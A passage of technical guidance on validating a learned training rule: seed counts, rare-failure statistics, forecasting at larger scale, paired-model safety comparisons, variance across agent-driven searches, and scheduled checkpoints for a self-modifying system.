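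### Measurements to make before relying on a learned rule

A developer should first rerun the chosen rule with new seeds and compare it with a hand-designed rule that has had the same amount of tuning. Smaller gains need more seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2% of the loss, four runs per rule are usually enough to detect a gain of 0.57%, but detecting a gain of 0.1% takes about 64 runs per rule.

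Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes more training runs than estimating an average. If ten runs produce no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 5%, the developer needs 59 runs without a failure, which is realistic only for small models.

To test extrapolation, the developer should train models of several sizes, write down a forecast for a larger model, and then train that model. The runs should reach the end of the learning-rate schedule and use the planned number of tokens per parameter, since the ranking of learning rules can change with either. If the forecast is wrong, repeating the test with AdamW shows whether the new rule is harder to forecast or the forecasting method is poor.

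A useful experiment for abilities and safety is to train pairs of models at several sizes, one with the old learning rule and one with the new, to the same loss. If the two models in a pair behave differently, safety results from the old rule no longer apply to the new one. If the difference grows with size, small models trained with the new rule are also a poor guide to large ones. Telling a 1% rate of bad responses from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 prompts per model. Each size also needs several seeds, because adding prompts only makes the measurement of one pair more precise.

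If agents will keep producing new rules, the developer also needs to know how much the search itself varies. *AlphaLab* (2026) measured this for agents that tuned the training of a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters. It ran one agent's search five times with identical inputs, so only the randomness in the agent's output differed. It also compared three language models as the agent in the same system, and their best results ranged from 0.758 to 0.970 bits per byte. Replacing the model that does the research can therefore matter far more than the 0.57% difference between RS-MR and Muon. Forecasts based on one agent's discoveries may need redoing when a new agent takes over.

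Before a run that can't be repeated, the developer should write down the expected loss curve and the limits that will trigger a stop. They should also practise switching from the new rule to a hand-designed one partway through a smaller run. A system that changes its own rule needs to stop changing it at scheduled points, so that the developer can save the rule, run the full set of tests against the original reference, and let training continue only with a version that has passed.
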